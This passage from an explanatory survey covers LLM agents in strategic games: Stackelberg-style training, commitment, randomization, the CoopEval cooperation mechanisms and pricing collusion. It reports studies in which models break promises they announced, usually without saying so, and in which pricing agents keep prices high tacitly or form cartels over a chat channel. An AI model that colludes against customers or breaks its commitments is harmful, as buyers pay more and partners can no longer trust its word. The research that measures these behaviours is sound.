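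$$r = 0.3\,h + 0.7\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(g-g^*)^2}{2 \times 0.15^2}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the difficulty. An answer with a score $s$ of at least 3 contributes $(10-s)/7$, one with a lower score contributes nothing, and $h$ is the average for the two answers. The gap between the scores, as a share of the nine-point range, is $g$. The target gap $g^*$ falls from 0.6 to 0.15 during training, so the leader starts by looking for clear wins and later looks for close contests. The formula gives these rewards:

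| Scores | Reward at the start | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 7 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

By the end, a tie between two excellent answers earns the leader more than a clear win does, even though a tie produces no preferred answer for the models to learn from.

The followers learn through either direct preference optimization (DPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO uses pairs of answers from the duels and makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, each model writes four answers to an instruction and the other models score them. The scores serve as rewards, which make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

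Hahn and colleagues tested both versions on three groups of models and 12 benchmarks. The strongest competing training method was Sparta Alignment, which their method extends. Sparta chooses instructions uniformly at random and trains with DPO. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Models | Sparta | New method, DPO | New method, GRPO | Gain of GRPO version over Sparta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
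| Nine specialized models | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 | 7.4% |
| Eight academic models | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 | 2.1% |
| Four general models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 | 5.2% |

The GRPO version changes both the choice of instructions and the training method, so the DPO version is a better test of the leader, although it also matches opponents differently from Sparta. The DPO version gains 4.6% and 1.3% in the first two groups and does slightly worse than Sparta in the third. In a mathematics run, the leader's probabilities stayed nearly uniform for the first five of eight training rounds. By the end, the leader favored its top five instructions by a factor of only about 1.6.

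Hahn and colleagues say training would settle at a Stackelberg equilibrium, but to reach one, a leader must anticipate how its strategy will change the follower's behavior as well as move first. A bandit algorithm in the audit game would learn that, at any given audit rate, skipping an audit earns 1 dollar more, so it would gradually stop auditing and end up with 2 dollars.

Letting the follower learn faster than the leader can bring training closer to a Stackelberg game, because the leader then faces something close to a best response. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the leader and follower are both small language models, and the follower receives the leader's response before writing its own. After a warm-up period, the follower's learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's.

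None of these followers has an owner with separate interests. Hahn and colleagues warn that someone who controlled one of the models could manipulate its judgments, raise its reputation and corrupt the others' training data.

### How models follow

Few experiments have one language model commit to a strategy and another respond to it. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (November 2025) still listed tests of language models on sequential games as future work. Most available evidence concerns only the leader or only the follower.

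Models can respond well to a predictable opponent. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that strong models stopped randomizing against weaker ones and exploited their patterns. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a language model competed with a firm that always made its Nash equilibrium choices. The model tried various strategies, and its choices converged to the equilibrium over 100 periods. It learned from feedback, but a follower in a one-time game has to find the best response immediately.

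The experiment also didn't test whether the model would produce less after a leader committed to a high output. In the earlier example of two producers facing a price of 15 minus total output, each earns 25 in equilibrium. If one commits to producing 7.5, the other's best response is only 3.75, and the leader earns 28.1 while the follower earns 14.1. Researchers could test this by committing one firm to 7.5 and checking whether a language model playing the other firm cuts its output.

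In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. A purely self-interested responder accepts any positive offer. Albayaydh and Zhao cite several studies in which language models rejected low offers unless told to maximize their payoff. Refusing costs the responder money, but a reputation for refusing can bring higher offers. If a proposer knows an agent rejects anything below 3 dollars out of 10, it will offer 3 instead of 1. The agent's owner may therefore prefer an agent that doesn't always choose the best response.

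### Nearly 300,000 games

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 298,357 games over 15 days in August 2026 for *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to share a sum of money. In the negotiation games, they traded an item whose value to each was private. In the persuasion games, a seller sent messages about quality and a buyer decided whether to buy. The researchers' five agents combined fixed rules with calls to Claude Sonnet 5, so the results don't describe a language model playing alone.

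The researchers used fixed rules to label the opponents' behavior. The most common label was a hard, competitive style in negotiation (44.6% of games) and bargaining (11.0%), and assertiveness in persuasion (16.5%). Opponents could receive several labels, and the bargaining percentages add up to only 32%, so at least two-thirds of bargaining opponents received none.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether agents did better when given a structured summary of the game and of play so far. The comparison covered only games against automated opponents that used the most common style. Each score is a percentile among results for the same role and settings, adjusted for the opponent.

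| Game | Games with summary | Games without | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 17 | 21 | +2.5 | −13.1 to +18.6 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 50 | +1.9 | −8.4 to +12.2 |
| Persuasion | 46 | 34 | −1.5 | −13.0 to +10.2 |
| Persuasion, revised agent | 93 | 101 | +7.3 | −0.4 to +15.0 |

The experiment doesn't show that the summary helped, because all the intervals include zero. In the first persuasion test, an agent could choose a different strategy and still send the same generic message. The revised agent used the summary to change its message or purchase decision.

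A simulation with 18,000 test cases per game gave more precise results. The summary changed the chosen strategy in 10.5% of bargaining cases, 12.8% of negotiation cases and 63.9% of persuasion cases. On a 100-point scale, the average score fell by 0.09 in bargaining, rose by 0.23 in negotiation and barely changed in persuasion. Knowing more about an opponent therefore affected decisions much more than scores, at least in this simulation. Neither experiment measured how close the agents came to the best response, or what an agent would have gained from a binding commitment.

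### Promises that nothing enforces

Language models often break promises that nothing enforces. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in one-shot games where each player's intended action was announced before the players chose. The models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make these promises.

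In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, and each agent wrote a private plan before its announcement. In groups where every agent ran on the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded.

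Broken announcements didn't always harm the group. In a game where diners split the bill, Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 in the Nash equilibrium. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others didn't, which produced payoff gaps from the first round.

Non-binding messages can still affect play. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small models exchanged one-sentence messages before each round of a repeated game. The share of rounds in which they switched actions fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. More stable play is easier for a partner to predict, but it doesn't necessarily lead to higher payoffs.

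### Carrying out a random strategy

Even a leader that can bind itself needs to randomize correctly to earn the full 3.50 in the audit game. Foster (2026) tested six models in *Do Language Models Mix?* on a game where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. Raising the first player's prize for one of the matches shouldn't change how often that player chooses each action in equilibrium. The player has to keep choosing each half the time so that the opponent can't exploit it.

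When this prize was largest and the models used reasoning, at least 95% of each model's choices were the action that could win it, about the same rate as for people in an earlier experiment. In a sample of their written reasoning, some models correctly calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then picked one action anyway. When the game was symmetric, the models nearly always chose whichever action came first in the prompt, so their choices split evenly only because Foster varied the order.

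Foster also gave the models exact probabilities to follow, with no opponent. When the probabilities were unequal, reasoning models almost always chose the more likely action. Showing the models their past choices didn't make their decisions random either. When told to choose each action half the time, five of the six models switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions.

A tool that supplied random numbers largely solved this problem. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the correct probability of each action and how often the models chose it.

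| Model | Given probabilities, no tool | Given probabilities, with tool | Matching game, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

With the tool, every model matched the probabilities it was given about as closely as the sample size allowed. In the game, the models had to choose the probabilities themselves and decide whether to use the tool. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the game was symmetric but in only 7% when the prize was larger. Against four of the models, an opponent that knew their habits could have earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

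Software can also track the probabilities. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), Sun and Li use one language model to represent a group of travelers. The model judges which routes worked well, and a fixed rule then raises the probability of those routes by smaller and smaller steps. Traffic settled close to equilibrium on all three networks they tested, but stayed unstable when language models made the full decision.

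The same division of labor would suit the retailer. A model told to audit 51% of jobs would probably audit every one, which would reduce the retailer's payoff from 3.49 to 3. If the model instead audited every other job, a tester that noticed the pattern would skimp on the unaudited ones, and the retailer would average 2.50. The retailer can avoid both problems by calculating the audit rate itself and letting a random number generator pick the jobs.

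## Getting agents to cooperate in social dilemmas: CoopEval

The retailer in the audit game got careful work by committing first. Commitment doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other commits to. Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, handle neighboring steps of a workflow and each earns 1 dollar. Either can spend 1 dollar documenting its work, which saves the other 2 dollars. The table gives A's payoff in dollars, then B's.

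| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns A 1 dollar more whether B cooperates or not, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 dollar each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Economists call this a social dilemma, in which every agent makes the best choice for itself and all end up worse off. Neither agent has private information here, so a rule that rewards honest reports would not help.

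In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to give agents an incentive to cooperate in this game and three others. They call these mechanisms, although each adds something to an existing game rather than turning reports into an allocation. Agents can still defect, and no outside money comes in.

### Four mechanisms on one payoff table

Under repetition, the same agents play again and again, and after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that another follows. Suppose each agent cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2 per round. Defecting now earns 3 once and 1 per round afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if

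$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac12 .$$

When $\delta$ = 0.8, as in most of the experiments, a game lasts five rounds on average, and an agent expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first (backward induction).

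Under reputation, partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's record. The arithmetic is the same if future partners punish a defector. But punishment looks like any other defection in the record. If B defects because A cheated someone earlier, C must also see A's record to recognize this as punishment. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested one version that showed a partner's own past games and another that also showed the histories of its earlier partners. In both versions, each agent judges the record for itself instead of relying on a score from a shared ledger.

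Under mediation, an agent can hand its decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. A good rule here is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, they get 2 each, whereas an agent that decides for itself while the other delegates gets at most 1. If the other agent doesn't delegate, delegating is the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore a dominant strategy.

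A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose A and B agree that each will pay the other 2 dollars for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only A cooperates, A ends up with 2 dollars and B with 1, which is a dollar less than B would get by cooperating. Any payment above 1 dollar makes cooperation dominant, as long as both agents sign the contract and someone can enforce it.

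Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can have an equilibrium that every agent prefers to mutual defection. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating, delegating or signing alone. The proofs therefore don't determine which equilibrium language models will reach.

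### What six models did

In the public goods game, three agents can each put a point into a pot, which grows by half before they divide it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but the agent that named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

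The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. The researchers told each one to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. Every combination of models played three times. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and then approved as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning design, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

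In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative choice lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, so the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of cooperative choices. The cooperation rates in the table come from this calculation. The last two columns cover all four games, on a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperative choices | Gain achieved, all games | Gain after selection |
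|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 77% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 | 41% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 1.36 | 36% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 84% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. The next table gives each model's own gain on the same scale.

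| Mechanism | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 14% | 9% | 13% | −13% | 9% |
| Repetition | 62% | 59% | 63% | 65% | 50% | 54% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 38% | 33% | 28% | 20% | 34% | 40% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 27% | 28% | 15% | 9% | 26% | 32% |
| Mediation | 86% | 76% | 87% | 85% | 24% | 58% |
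| Contracts | 56% | 83% | 106% | 114% | 45% | 78% |

Gemini could exceed 100% under contracts because other agents paid it. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though this average varied widely between repeats. A contract can thus raise the group's total but violate individual rationality by leaving an agent that accepts bad terms worse off.

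Contracts outperformed mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game, where contracts achieved 88% of the possible gain and mediation achieved 47%. In the other three games, they were within about 4 percentage points of each other. With three players, a sound mediator has to stop cooperating when one agent stays out, so a single agent that fails to delegate can deprive everyone of the gain. One refusal also cancels a contract, but the models signed contracts more reliably than they delegated.

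Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and longer records made it less effective. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In the simpler version, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 54% to 32%, even though a good record should be more valuable when more rounds are expected.

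The "after selection" column comes from a calculation in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most. Without a mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o and leaves only defectors. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favors models that cooperate well with one another. The calculation assumes a large population. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) studied selection in a game where six agents pay into a pool to avert a loss. Within a single group, selection favored the model that paid least. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups selected this way reached their target in 47% of games, against 76% for models chosen at random. In a mixed population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favored a model that paid exactly its share.

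### Bad designs and refused offers

An agent may be right not to delegate to a badly designed mediator. One mediator in CoopEval's sample prompts cooperates on an agent's behalf even when no other agent delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other agent would then earn 3 points by defecting, compared with 2 by delegating. Another sample prompt includes a contract that takes 6 points from an agent for cooperating and gives it 11 for defecting. If agents defect under such rules, the mistake was in the proposal or the vote.

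Tewolde and colleagues evaluated the proposed mediators and contracts separately from how the agents played. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators made universal delegation a Nash equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Proposed contracts made cooperation dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's contracts worked 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

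The trust game needs a larger payment, which may explain some of these failures. The agent holding the investment can gain 10 points by keeping everything, so the contract has to shift the payoffs by at least 10 points in favor of sharing. The two players also have different roles, which seems to make bargaining harder in general. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests agents that write their own contracts, also reports poor performance when the parties' positions were unequal.

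Agents usually had a good proposal to choose from. In most games, at least one received every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents nearly always signed the winning contract. Under mediation, agents often failed at the last step, delegating to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was dominant but still picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable". Giving every group the same sound contract or mediator would separate agents' willingness to cooperate from their skill at designing these mechanisms.

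Contracts did much worse in a busier setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered three perishable goods for 200 rounds while the researchers gradually added programs that always cheated. Honest agents averaged 1,556 points each with a mediator that could carry out trades, 1,209 with messages alone, 1,130 with contracts and 1,105 with public reputation scores.

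The contracts slowed trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages alone, because each contract needed a proposal, a review and two signatures. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The penalty was a fixed 6 points whatever the size of the trade, so breaking a large contract could still leave an agent better off. The agents in the messages-only market already remembered their partners and met them repeatedly, so the experiment measures what each mechanism adds to repeated interaction.

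Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with agents that made unverifiable accusations about real trades and flooded others with false offers. Honest agents' earnings fell by 13%. But they ran each condition only once, and earnings had risen by 14% under an earlier attack, so chance could account for differences of this size.

### Mediating the choice of agent

Owners also face a dilemma before their agents meet, because the best agent to deploy depends on what the other owners deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose a mediator for this choice. It can restrict which models or tools owners may use, pay them for certain choices, recommend combinations, or reveal information that only the platform has, but it does not make moves for the agents.

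In one example, two owners choose between plain language and a structured format for their agents' messages. Both lose 2 if the formats differ. If both use plain language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. The mediator promises 8 extra to an owner that chooses plain language when the other doesn't. This promise makes plain language the dominant choice for both owners, so both choose it and the mediator never pays.

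Restricting owners' choices can raise total welfare but leave one owner worse off. In another example, two owners can deploy a stronger or a cheaper model, and one of them can also use a pricing tool. Banning the tool raises total welfare in equilibrium from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers that owner's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to average results from bargaining games between 13 older models. With no mediator, the only equilibrium had a total payoff of about 0.073. Limiting both owners to a set of Gemini models raised it by 11.26%. The set had to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash, which would have created a second, worse equilibrium. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for owners who followed the advice, raised the total by 29.6% to 0.0952, or by about 20% after subtracting the vouchers' cost of 0.0073.

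These gains were calculated from recorded games, and no owners took part. The calculations assume that the mediator knows every owner's payoff for every pair of models and that owners play the predicted equilibrium. An owner with private costs could misreport them to get a larger voucher, so a real platform would face the reporting problem that VCG was designed to solve. Madmon and Tennenholtz leave mediators without this knowledge to future research.

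### Known endings, third parties and messages

Backward induction predicts that players who know which round is last will not cooperate, and experiments with language models support this prediction. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the first attack ended the game. Every game could last up to ten periods, but agents knew this in only one version. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack. The rates for individual models were calculated from the published differences.

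| Model | Unknown end | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Even Sonnet went from never attacking to always attacking when it knew when the game would end. In 60 of the 80 games with a known end, an agent attacked in the first period, often after reasoning backward from the tenth. The Gemini agents in Yao and colleagues' production game, by contrast, kept cooperating until the last two rounds, possibly because they could respond to a rival's move. Here, the first attack ended the game, so no one could retaliate.

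With a third agent, each player faces two possible attackers instead of one, and any one agent can end the peace. In 51 of the 65 three-agent games that ended in an attack, at least two agents attacked at the same time.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Almost the whole difference appeared in the first period, when 33 games with messages ended in an attack, compared with 51 without. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so none had yet read anything from its opponent. The prospect of talking, or the different wording of the prompt, must have caused most of the drop. Later messages may have helped to keep the peace, but attacks were rare after the first period even without them.

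### Incentive or habit

Sonnet's restraint could come from valuing future rounds or from a trained tendency to cooperate. Huynh and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying the stakes in a ten-round game. Each of six players starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool every round. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability $p$. Contributing an equal share of the target leaves each player with 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves each with $40(1-p)$ on average, so the group should meet the target only if $p$ is above one-half, and contributing helps nobody when $p$ is zero.

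In the main experiment, the researchers didn't tell the models what to aim for. In another version, they used neutral wording and told each model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average total paid by each player in groups where all six players ran on the same model.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
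|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models paid even at zero risk. Neutral wording alone hardly changed this, so most of the change came from stating the goal. Even with that goal, Claude and Gemini paid as much at 10% risk as at 90%. Strong risk aversion could explain that, but it can't explain paying at zero risk. When asked which strategy earned more at each level of risk, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly, yet in the same games they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk.

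The stated goal may also explain why most models defected in CoopEval's single-round games but contributed here. Tewolde and colleagues always told models to maximize their own points, so their baseline shows how models play when given a selfish goal. An owner who doesn't give that instruction might see more cooperation. The difference between single and repeated games rules out a habit of cooperating regardless of the rules, but the models may have learned to associate repeated games with cooperation, as textbooks do.

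Tewolde and colleagues tested only chances of another round between 70% and 90%, and repetition worked about equally well across that range. This result doesn't show whether agents respond to incentives or cooperate out of habit, because cooperation can be worthwhile whenever the chance is at least 50%. A better comparison would keep the wording fixed and lower the chance to 30%, where no threat of future punishment makes cooperation worthwhile. Researchers could also offer the same contract with a payment of either 50 cents or 2 dollars. An agent that responds to incentives would cooperate only for the larger payment, while one that cooperates out of habit would do so for both.

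*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) keeps the payoffs the same but shows agents a score for how similar their partner is to them, which can induce cooperation. If two agents are so alike that they always make the same choice, each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. To test whether agents cooperate for this reason or out of simple favoritism, researchers could show the same high score in a game where mutual defection pays more than mutual cooperation.

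## When agents combine against the market: collusion in pricing and output

In CoopEval's games, agents can gain by cooperating and leave nobody else worse off. When agents bid or sell in the same market, cooperation often benefits them by harming the people they trade with, and a strategy-proof auction doesn't prevent this.

Suppose three agents value an hour on a processor at 10, 9 and 2 dollars in a second-price auction. If all three bid their true values, the first wins, pays 9 and gains 1. If the second agent stays out, the first pays only 2. The first two agents can share the extra 7 dollars, which the seller loses.

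| | Seller receives | First agent gains | Second agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bids | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Second agent stays out | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| The same, with the 7 dollars split equally | 2 | 4.50 | 3.50 |

Strategy-proofness protects only against agents that act alone. The second agent's only gain from staying out of the auction is a payment made outside it.

Economists call such a group a bidding ring. The second-price rule makes this ring stable, because the first agent still bids 10 and the second can't profit by breaking its promise. In a first-price auction, the first agent would have to bid just over 2 to benefit from the deal, and the second could then bid 3 and gain 6.

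Because values are private, members of the ring can also lie to each other about them. If the second agent's value were really 4, its staying out would save the first agent only 2 dollars. By claiming a value of 9, the second agent could still demand 3.50, leaving the first worse off than if it had refused the deal.

Agents that meet repeatedly don't need side payments to collude. They can take turns staying out of the auction, which earns one an average of $4 per auction and the other $3.50. They may not even need to discuss it. Economists use the term "tacit collusion" for high prices that arise without an explicit agreement.

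### High prices without instructions to collude

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would keep prices high when their instructions mentioned only profit. In the current version, from August 2026, the main experiment has two sellers, each using a GPT-4 agent to set its price in each of 300 periods. Their products are similar but not identical, so the seller with the higher price loses only some of its customers. The agents see both sellers' past prices and their own sales and profits, and they write notes to themselves for the next period. They don't know the demand formula and can't send each other messages.

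If a unit costs the sellers $1, both charge $1.47 in the single-round equilibrium, while a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.93. The researchers ran two prompts 21 times each. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the second added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more.

Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Under the second, the price averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, the average was $1.79.

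Fish and colleagues attribute the high prices partly to fear of a price war. They returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Across 3,024 such decisions, the price rose by an average of 4 cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. Under the first prompt, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's price in the next period was only about 1 cent lower on average. By the demand formula, a seller at the monopoly price would earn 22% more by cutting its price to $1.66. If its rival reacted only as strongly as these averages suggest, the seller would still earn 16% more once the rival had fully adjusted. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction, but the high prices seem to last mainly because agents don't try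 such cuts. When agents with different prompts competed in the same market, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

An owner can't rule out this behavior by asking the model about it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

Agents that can talk may collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated auctions with an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels, although their instructions were only to maximize profit. One seller's agent proposed that everyone ask 63, the buyers' highest bid.

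### Dividing products between firms

Firms can also avoid competing by selling different products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms decide how much of two products to make over 50 rounds. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total output.

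In the single-round equilibrium, each firm makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price of both rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

Lin and colleagues tested six models and found that many divided the products between the firms, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm gave up one product, and consumer surplus (what the products are worth to customers minus what they pay) fell to 72.6% of its equilibrium level. If its rival was making 60 units of the product it had abandoned, a firm could have earned 200 more in a round by making 20. The researchers interpret the firms' restraint as fear of retaliation. However, they also told the models in the prompt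 that making very little or none of a product could be justified when its cost was high, which comes close to suggesting the division.

Specialization can lower prices for customers, because each firm makes what it can produce most cheaply. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the experiment often ended with each firm making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the firms specialize in opposite products, the price is 57.50, which is below the equilibrium price, and they earn slightly less than they would by competing normally.

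### Who leads and who profits

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same model, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) mixed four small models in markets with four sellers. Each market was run 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, a profit gain of 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. Prices count as stable if they changed in no more than five of the last 50 periods.

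| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned little because they charged so much that customers left, so low profits in this table don't always mean low prices. Prices also settled in only 11 of 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of 120 runs without one.

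Gemini raised prices most, because it always opened at 3.00 and its price stopped falling while it was still high. But it earned less than the sellers that followed it. In the markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. That difference gave DeepSeek a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time. Lee points out that a rule against leading price rises would therefore penalize the seller that gained least.

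The lack of retaliation also raises doubts about how strategic these prices were. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half its competitive profit. Models that start high and then stop adjusting can therefore harm customers without benefiting the sellers.

These rankings are fragile. Lee used the cheapest version of each model, with little or no reasoning and a single prompt. After correction for multiple tests, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from the same-model markets on the main test. On a second test, the market with Gemini and Claude and the market with all four models did.

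Findings also differ on whether sharing a model affects collusion. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theory of how two sellers can collude because they use the same model. In experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, however, pairs of different models divided markets about as much as identical pairs did. In Lee's markets, the effect of mixing models depended on which ones were used.

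How a seller connects its model to the market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In a single round, competition pushes the price in such a market almost down to cost, and most ordinary learning programs ended up at that price. Language models that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that hiding rivals' prices caused the change.

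*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* compared pricing agents in English and Portuguese and found that even the language of the simulation can affect the result.

### A governance graph with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to stop the market division that Lin and colleagues had found. They used a governance graph, which lists the states a firm can be in and the events that move it between them. The main states are active, warned, fined and suspended. Software publishes the list before the first round, can impose only the sanctions on it, and records every step in a permanent log.

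After each round, a program that doesn't use a language model checks the firms' output for four signs of coordination:

- Firms make large changes in output in the same direction at the same time.
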